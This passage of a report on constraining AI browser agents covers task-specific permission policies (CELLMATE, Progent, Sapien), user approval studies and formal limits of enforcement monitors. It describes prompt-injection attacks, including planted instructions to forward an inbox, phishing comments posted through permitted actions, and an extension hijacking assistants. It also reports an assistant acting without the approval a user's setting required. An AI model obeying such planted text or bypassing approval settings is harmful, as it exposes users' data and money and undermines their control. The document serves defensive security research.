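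### Choosing from a prewritten list

CELLMATE divides the work among several of these authors. The website supplies the agent sitemap, the website or a trusted third party writes the policies, and a model chooses among them in two steps:

1. It reads the user's request and lists the websites that the request names. If the user wants the items on a shopping list in Gmail put into an Amazon cart, it should return gmail.com and amazon.com.
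2. For each site, it reads the request again, along with the descriptions of that site's policies. It picks the smallest set of policies that is enough for the task and fills in values such as a $50 maximum.

The model sees no ordinary web pages in either step, so a planted review can't influence its choice.

Write *N* for the actions a task needs and *A*(*S*) for the actions that a set of policies *S* allows. The model is looking for the *S* with the smallest *A*(*S*) such that:

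*N* ⊆ *A*(*S*)

A task may have no single narrowest policy that is sufficient for it. Suppose one policy lets the agent update the cart and view past orders, and another lets it update the cart and view saved addresses. Either is enough for a task that only updates the cart, and neither is narrower than the other. Meng and colleagues therefore require whoever writes a site's policies to arrange them so that the narrowest sufficient choice is always clear.

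For the coffee maker, the model should pick policies for viewing products, updating the cart and placing an order of up to $50. The user doesn't have to forbid a subscription, because CELLMATE blocks every listed action that no chosen policy allows. Limiting the number of orders is harder, because somebody still has to decide that "a coffee maker" means one order and set the counter to match.

### The 209-task benchmark

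Meng and colleagues tested the second step on 209 tasks. They started from WebBench, an existing set of web tasks, and rewrote its vaguer requests. For example, they turned a request to add a "striped off-shoulder top" to a Shein cart and note the price into one that named the brand and size and said to check out if the total was under $50. Two researchers separately labelled the smallest sufficient set of policies for each task and settled their disagreements. These are the shares of tasks that each model got right:

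| Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, policies (149) | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Travel, policies (36) | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Version control, policies (24) | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Retail, policies and values (32) | 84.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |
| Travel, policies and values (5) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three models had more trouble with values than with policies. When asked to add a Dyson hair dryer to the cart and then change the quantity to 3, they often left out the quantity for the first step. Only 32 retail tasks had values to fill in, so one mistake changes a score by about 3 percentage points. The models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But a researcher tidied up the test requests first, which won't happen for real users.

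Models made three kinds of mistakes when choosing policies. The first was confusing similar objects. When asked to create a John Lewis wishlist and add a sofa costing less than $300, a model chose the policy for adding items to the shopping cart, apparently because that policy had a price limit. The second was allowing too much. When asked to create a GitHub repository, a model might also permit optional extras, such as an initial README file. The third was allowing too little. When asked to create a Shein board called "Summer Styles" and rename it "Resort Collection", a model chose the policy for creating a board but not the one for renaming it.

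As with lists of permitted changes, users will notice a missing permission but probably not an unneeded one. Confusing a wishlist with a cart both blocks the right action and permits a wrong one.

CELLMATE grants nothing if the request names no website. For example, it accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but rejects "purchase a coffee maker". In a separate test with 136 requests that named no site, the models correctly returned an empty list 96% to 99% of the time. Most errors came from brand names. If a request was to post a question on a Sony television's product page, models often returned sony.com. Rejecting requests that name no site is safe but inconvenient, since one of the main reasons to use a shopping agent is to find the cheapest shop.

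### Rules that a model writes from scratch

Most websites have no prewritten policies, but a model can write rules for a task without them. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. The model can revise these rules as the agent gathers more information.

Suppose the user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes new rules that let the agent read the messages and post there. Another message contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose a rule allowing that too.

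Progent handles such proposals with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything another doesn't. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only when:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any change that widens the rules needs approval. The solver can't distinguish Alice's request from the stranger's, since both widen the rules, but it guarantees that neither takes effect unnoticed.

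On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks. The researchers automatically approved every expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user, though only 6% of updates were expansions. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer brought it to zero. The tests used GPT-4o, so the starting rates would be lower with a current model.

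*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from Google whose rules also depend on what the agent has already done. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a plain list of permitted tools has to include sending money, which lets the agent send any amount to anyone. A Sapien policy makes the agent read the transaction list first, and allows a payment only if the recipient is a sender on that list and the amount also appears there.

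The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and the tools' documentation, but normally nothing that the agent reads later. If the user delegates the details, as in "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the list.

To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. These are the shares of attacks that the policies ruled out:

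| Test | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 23–35% | 63–85% |

The attacks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, misuse tools the task itself needs. In one, the agent has to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection to "strong hire". Most of the attacks that got past Sapien were of this kind, with a permitted action and only the content wrong. CELLMATE has the same weakness with harmful comments.

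Sapien completed 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent with no policy. Some tasks failed because the model wrote rules for data it hadn't seen. In one case, the rule required "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, which was most of the running time.

These attack figures and CELLMATE's accuracy figures measure different things, so they don't show which method is better. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that preapproved templates are less flexible but easier to verify. A model that picks the wrong template can still grant only what a person has already written and described, whereas one that writes its own rules can make subtler mistakes. In one Sapien error, the model misnamed an input, so the rule left the real input unrestricted. *Agent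 Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that nobody can fully check whether a formal policy matches a request, because the request is ambiguous.

The two systems also treat vague requests differently. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox has emails from two Bobs, Sapien lets the agent reply to either. This finishes more tasks than a refusal would, but it also lets an attacker pose as the second Bob.

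Prewritten policies have a further advantage for browser agents. Progent and Sapien both need tools with meaningful names and inputs. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't yet handle clicks in a browser. They suggest limiting clicks to a region of the screen, but the semantic gap is a problem for that approach. A model could perhaps write rules over the named actions in a sitemap, but somebody would have to write the sitemap first.

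### What current products let users set

Products mostly don't turn the user's request into a specification. Their users or developers set permissions directly, and these settings usually stay the same across tasks.

agent-browser, a command-line program that lets AI agents operate a browser, has some of the most detailed controls. According to agent-browser's *Security*, a developer can list the permitted domains and can allow, deny or require confirmation for types of action, such as navigating, clicking, filling in forms and uploading files. The program denies any action that nobody confirms within 60 seconds. All these controls are optional, and by default the agent may go anywhere and do anything.

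Permission to click is a low-level rule, so it covers every button on a permitted page. The domain list doesn't work with an existing Chrome profile or a saved session, because pages could load before the restrictions apply. The agent therefore has to log in again, and it can do so using an encrypted password store that is never exposed to the model.

Michael and Roesner tried several consumer products in May and June 2026:

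| Product | What the user could set | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | No approval in advance | The user had to approve every action covered by a permission |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It acted freely, including in Gmail |
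| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Automatic review by a model, on or off for the whole session | It asked the user by default |

In one test with the setting on "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and a log entry marked the action as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. An unsent draft is harmless, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked. Vendors change these products often, so some of this behaviour may no longer occur.

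The only browser agent in the table was the only agent with no permission settings. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that the user can barely inspect or control.

### What people do when asked

Constant prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving" (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed this effect within a single session.

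People may review plans more carefully than individual prompts. Hyrax, a software blog, reports from Anthropic's data that Claude Code users approve nearly every individual prompt but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. This favours showing people a specification once, at the start, but the evidence is only suggestive because users might reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous. A participant in the W3C discussion similarly wanted the user to grant access to, say, Gmail when the task begins, with the agent logged out of everything else.

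A user could also answer for many tasks in advance by writing standing rules. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a task description may leave out the user's preferences, which such rules could supply. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

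Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
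|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, deferring most decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. Yan couldn't establish why, but perhaps having set rules made people feel that the remaining requests were safe. The gap between the second and third groups could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The comparison is also less reliable because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third group.

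Approving an action wasn't always a mistake. All 31 people in the third group who got the question let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them may have thought the call was a good idea. Approving the lounge pass is harder to justify, but 19 of 31 did.

The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the software had denied everything the model referred, it would have blocked all seven, but also 3 of the 11 actions the task required. A specification for that day's tasks could have blocked the seven and allowed the other three, because it would depend on what the tasks required rather than on how the user feels about spending money in general.

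CELLMATE shows its confirmation dialog once per task, which should cause less fatigue than a prompt for every action, but users may still start confirming out of habit. If the model chooses the right policies for about 97% of retail tasks, as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, a shopper will see about 30 correct dialogs for each one with a mistake. The dialog would probably work better if it emphasised the details the model filled in, such as one order and the saved address, more than the $50 limit the user typed.

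## What a specification can guarantee, and on which assumptions

Once the user has confirmed the rules for a task, software that enforces them on the browser's requests can guarantee that no forbidden request leaves the browser, whatever the model does. This guarantee assumes that every request passes through the software, that the software matches each request to the right action, and that the rules are right.

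### Three premises and a short argument

The guarantee rests on three premises:

1. Complete mediation: every request from the agent's session reaches the enforcer first, and a request that the enforcer blocks goes no further.
2. Correct matching: the enforcer assigns each request to the action it really performs, with the right values, such as the order total.
3. Right rules: the rules deny every action that the user would want to forbid.

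Suppose the agent tries to send a forbidden request, such as one that changes the delivery address. If mediation is complete, the request reaches the enforcer. If matching is correct, the enforcer classifies it as ChangeAddress. If the rules are right, they deny ChangeAddress, so the enforcer blocks the request and the shop never receives it. The same reasoning applies to any other forbidden request.

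The argument does not depend on how the model behaves, so it holds equally for a model that is confused, hijacked or deliberately hostile. This is also why tests of CELLMATE could use attack scripts in place of a model. The guarantee is weaker when one of the premises relies on a model. For instance, if a model chooses the rules, the third premise is only as reliable as that choice.

Besides a check in the right place, complete mediation requires two conditions that Schneider explained in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000): the monitored program must not be able to alter the enforcer, and the enforcer must be able to stop the program. CELLMATE's extension keeps its count of past orders in local storage, so an agent that could reset the count to zero could order again.

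The guarantee covers only requests. It doesn't ensure that the agent will buy a coffee maker or that the user's private information will stay private.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which say that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definition of liveness and set it beside one of safety. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of runs. *P* is a safety property if, for every run *σ*:

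*σ* ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀*β*: *σ*ᵢ*β* ∉ *P*

Here *σ*ᵢ is the first *i* states of the run and *β* is any continuation. If a run breaks a safety property, there is a point after which nothing can repair it. *P* is a liveness property if every partial run *α* can still turn out well:

∀*α* ∃*β*: *αβ* ∈ *P*

"The agent never contacts an origin outside the list" is a safety property, because once the agent contacts such an origin, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "The agent never sends a ChangeAddress request" and "the agent places at most one order" are safety properties for the same reason. "The agent eventually orders a coffee maker" is a liveness property, because an agent that has not ordered one yet still might, however long it has been running.

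Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For an ordinary program, being correct means never stopping with a wrong answer (safety) and eventually stopping (liveness). In the coffee-maker specification, the safety part is that the agent never makes a forbidden change and never finishes in a state that isn't permitted. The liveness part is that the agent finishes, which is needed because an agent that reloads the search page forever satisfies the safety part.

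### What a blocking monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the steps so far, which don't show whether a run currently in violation will recover. If it lets the run continue, the program may stop with the violation still in place, but if it halts the run, it may stop one that would have recovered.

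Schneider describes such monitors as security automata. An automaton has a set of states and a list of the steps it accepts in each one, and the monitor stops any step that isn't on the list. The limits on the coffee-maker order need only two states:

| State | View a product | Order at $50 or less | Order above $50 | Change the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order yet | Allow | Allow, and move to "Ordered" | Block | Block |
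| Ordered | Allow | Block | Block | Block |

CELLMATE blocks a request that violates the policy and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors end the run. Schneider shows that giving monitors the option to block a request and continue does not change which policies they can enforce.

Several monitors can also run together and enforce all of their policies. An employer's list of websites, a browser's restrictions and the user's limit on orders can therefore come from three different suppliers. Adding a stricter rule never breaks a safety property, though it may block useful work.

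In one of Schneider's examples, an automaton can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except serving the customer. It can't make the seller serve, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Similarly, rules that prevent a browser agent from buying the wrong machine can't ensure that it buys the right one.

### Holding actions back, adding them, and deadlines

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can edit the program's actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program runs as if they had happened, then release them all once the series is valid. Database transactions work in much the same way.

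Suppose a policy requires any run that takes an action to eventually write an audit record. A run that has acted violates the policy until the record is written, so a monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce the policy. An editing monitor can enforce it by holding back the program's actions until the program writes the record.

Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two standards. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves runs that were already valid. A total ban on agents is sound but not transparent, because it blocks every valid run.

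Editing is less useful in a browser than this theory suggests, because the monitor has to make a withheld action appear to have happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't do this with an email if the program then waits for a reply. Most steps on a website have the same problem. When the agent clicks "Add to cart", the next page comes from the shop's server, and a monitor can't produce that page without a copy of the shop. In practice, the monitor can hold back mainly the last request of a task, because the agent needs that response least.

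A harness that inserts actions can press "Place order" on the agent's behalf, but it can't restock a sold-out machine or supply a confirmation code that only the user has.

A deadline is a safety property, because missing it can't be undone, but a monitor can't enforce it. If the agent must order before a sale ends at 6 pm, the monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this by separating the actions a monitor can block from those, like the passage of time, that it can only observe. A policy is enforceable only if the monitor can prevent every violation by blocking an action.

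One of the paper's examples forbids logins for three units of time after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking them. Another requires a delivery within three units of time after each request. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because the passage of time breaks it and the monitor can't block that. For the coffee maker, a monitor can therefore enforce "wait ten minutes after the bank declines the card" but not "order by 6 pm".

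### Secrecy depends on more than one run

Secrecy is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, because nobody can judge it from a single run. Take the earlier case of an agent that reads the user's calendar and then picks a delivery slot. Here are two versions of it:

| | User is free on Tuesday | User is free on Thursday | What the slot reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Picks Tuesday | Picks Thursday | When the user is at home |
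| Agent B | Picks Tuesday | Picks Tuesday | Nothing |

In a week when the user is free on Tuesday, an agent that leaks the user's calendar can take exactly the same steps as one that doesn't. A monitor that watches only that run can't distinguish them, because they differ in what they would have done in another week. A requirement that forbids the leak therefore has to relate several runs to one another. Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties in 2008, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys them.

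A monitor can still enforce a stricter safety property that rules out the leak, such as "send nothing to the shop after reading the calendar", but this also stops agent B, which leaks nothing. Information-flow labels are more precise, but they also block some harmless transfers.

Adding a rule can break secrecy, even though it can't break a safety property. For example, suppose an agent picks delivery slots at random, so that its choice reveals nothing about the user's calendar. If someone adds a rule that blocks any slot when the user is out, every order that gets through falls at a time when the user is home, and the shop can work out part of the calendar. Schneider makes the general point that a set of runs may reveal nothing while a subset of those runs reveals something.

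### A malicious extension beside the agent

Complete mediation is the assumption most vulnerable to other software in the browser. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the firm Forever Security used one ordinary browser extension to take control of the AI assistants in those four browsers and of Anthropic's Claude extension. The attack, called BragJack, needed only two common permissions and worked by impersonating the assistant's vendor.

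In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude, the extension could direct the agent. In Chrome, it could not direct the agent, but it could read the user's files and switch on the camera and microphone. These were demonstrations, and they required the victim to have already installed the extension. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The results for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come only from the firm's own account.

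Suppose the user has both an enforcer like CELLMATE and an extension of this kind. If the extension only gives the agent instructions, the enforcer still blocks the address change, because its guarantee doesn't depend on who directs the agent.

The extension could do more damage before the task begins. If it submits a request in the user's name, the model that chooses the rules will choose ones that suit the attacker, and only the confirmation dialog can stop the attack. The extension might also interfere directly with CELLMATE, which is itself an extension.

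Meng and colleagues assume that the user has no such extension, and remark that one would be a bigger problem than prompt injection. They are largely right, because an extension that can change web pages can probably press "Place order" without an agent. But BragJack also gave the extension powers that extensions aren't supposed to have. When an assistant reads a file on the user's computer, it sends no request to a website, so a check on web requests can't block it.

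An employer can use Chrome's policies to decide which extensions staff may install. A home user could run the agent in a separate browser profile with no other extensions. Moving the enforcer into the browser would make it harder to tamper with, although several of the assistants that BragJack took over were built into the browser too.

### Effects that the server triggers

A permitted request can trigger further actions on the server. Bechard and colleagues note that in business systems an agent's errors can cascade across records, approvals and later steps in a workflow. Suppose a specification allows an employee's agent to submit one purchase request for a $48 coffee maker. The purchasing system automatically approves anything under $50, sends the order to a default supplier, and enrols the office in that supplier's monthly deliveries. The guarantee held because the browser sent only the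 permitted request, but it did not prevent the unwanted subscription.

Extending the guarantee from requests to effects requires a fourth premise, that the server makes a forbidden change only when it receives a forbidden request. CELLMATE starts from a weaker premise. Meng and colleagues observe that every operation with a side effect involves some request to the server, but the rules may allow that request for good reason.

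In Basin and colleagues' terms, the enrolment is an action that the enforcer can at best observe. The enforcer can prevent it only by blocking the purchase request that triggers it, which also stops the office from buying the coffee maker. If the request has a field that declines monthly deliveries, a rule can require that field. Otherwise, the harness has to look for the subscription afterwards and cancel it.

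All of this assumes that somebody knows about the enrolment. Schneider similarly warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". That author could at least examine the software, whereas someone writing a rule for another company's shop can't read the server's code. An employer can test its own systems by performing each permitted action once on a test copy and comparing the records before and after, but this will miss effects that occur only in special cases, such as at the end of a financial year.

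### Harm through a permitted action

If a user asks an agent to comment "we are working on it" on a GitLab issue, the rules have to permit commenting. A hijacked agent can then post a link to a phishing site, and the enforcer will allow it as an ordinary comment.

Whether this breaks a premise depends on how strictly one reads "right rules". The user never wanted that comment, so on a strict reading the rules are wrong. But a rule that can only allow or deny commenting cannot be right. Meng and colleagues regard the problem as a basic trade-off in least privilege and suggest finer policies, checks by the website itself, or additional defences.

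The request contains the text of the comment, so finer rules are possible. Each one stops more and costs more:

| Rule for the comment | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the issue the user named | Comments elsewhere in the project | Very little |
| One comment per task | Flooding the issue | The agent can't post a correction |
| No links, and at most 200 characters | Most phishing, and long leaks of private data | Comments that cite a document |
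| Exactly the words the user gave | Every other text | The agent can't write anything itself |
| A model approves the text | Some abuse that nobody listed | False alarms, delay, and a model that an attacker can fool |

For this task, the best rule is to require the exact wording, because the user supplied it. If the request had been "reply to the customer's complaint", no fixed rule could separate a good reply from a damaging one. That would require a content check, which can make mistakes. If the check wrongly stops 2% of harmless comments, it will interrupt an agent about 20 times for every 1,000 harmless comments it tries to post.

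Comments can also trigger effects on the server. On GitLab, a comment with "/close" on its own line closes the issue if the user has permission to close it. A rule that allows any comment text therefore allows more than commenting, which is easy to miss when the sitemap lists the action as "comment".

### Errors over a thousand tasks

Even a perfect enforcer will sometimes enforce the wrong rules, because a model chooses them. The rules can be too narrow, which blocks useful work, or too wide, which permits harm. The model can make mistakes in picking the websites, the policies or the values, such as a price limit.

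The inputs below are assumptions. The total error rates are round numbers roughly similar to those measured for CELLMATE, and the split between narrow and wide is a guess. The rate for values assumes that a fifth of tasks need a value and that the model gets a tenth of those wrong.

| Choice | Assumed share of tasks with rules too narrow | Assumed share of tasks with rules too wide |
|---|---|---|
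| Websites | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Policies | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Values | 1.5% | 0.5% |

If errors in the three choices are independent, the chance that a task has no error of a given type is the product of the chances at each step:

Too narrow: 1 − (0.992 × 0.985 × 0.985) ≈ 3.8%

Too wide: 1 − (0.998 × 0.985 × 0.995) ≈ 2.2%

Out of 1,000 tasks, about 38 lack a permission they need and about 22 have one they don't need. Users will mostly notice only the 38 that lack a permission.

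A permission that is too wide does harm only if something makes the agent use it. Assume that 10 of the 1,000 tasks run into a planted instruction, that the model obeys every time, and that without a specification all 10 end in harm. With one, an attack can still succeed in two ways:

- Through a mistaken permission. Even if every such permission happens to be the one the attacker needs, this adds only 10 × 0.022, or about 0.2 harmful tasks.
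- Through an action that the task really does require, such as posting a comment. If one attack in ten can work this way, that adds 10 × 0.1, or 1 harmful task.

The total falls from 10 harmful tasks to about 1.2, and in most of those that remain, the model chose the correct rules. Halving the selection errors would prevent about 0.1 harmful tasks per thousand, while halving the misuse of permitted actions would prevent 0.5. On these assumptions, finer rules would prevent more harm than a model that chooses rules more accurately. The least certain input is the figure of one attack in ten. Sapien's policies left between 5% and 37% of attacks possible, depending on the benchmark and the model, and at the upper end there would be almost 4 harmful tasks.

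Assuming the errors are independent is also generous, since a vaguely worded request may well lead the model to choose both the wrong policy and the wrong value. That concentrates the errors in fewer tasks but makes each of those worse. Repetition matters even more. If a company runs the same order 1,000 times under one saved specification, there is a 2.2% chance that all 1,000 runs have excess permissions, rather than 22 runs that do. The company should therefore have a person check the specification once before the first order.
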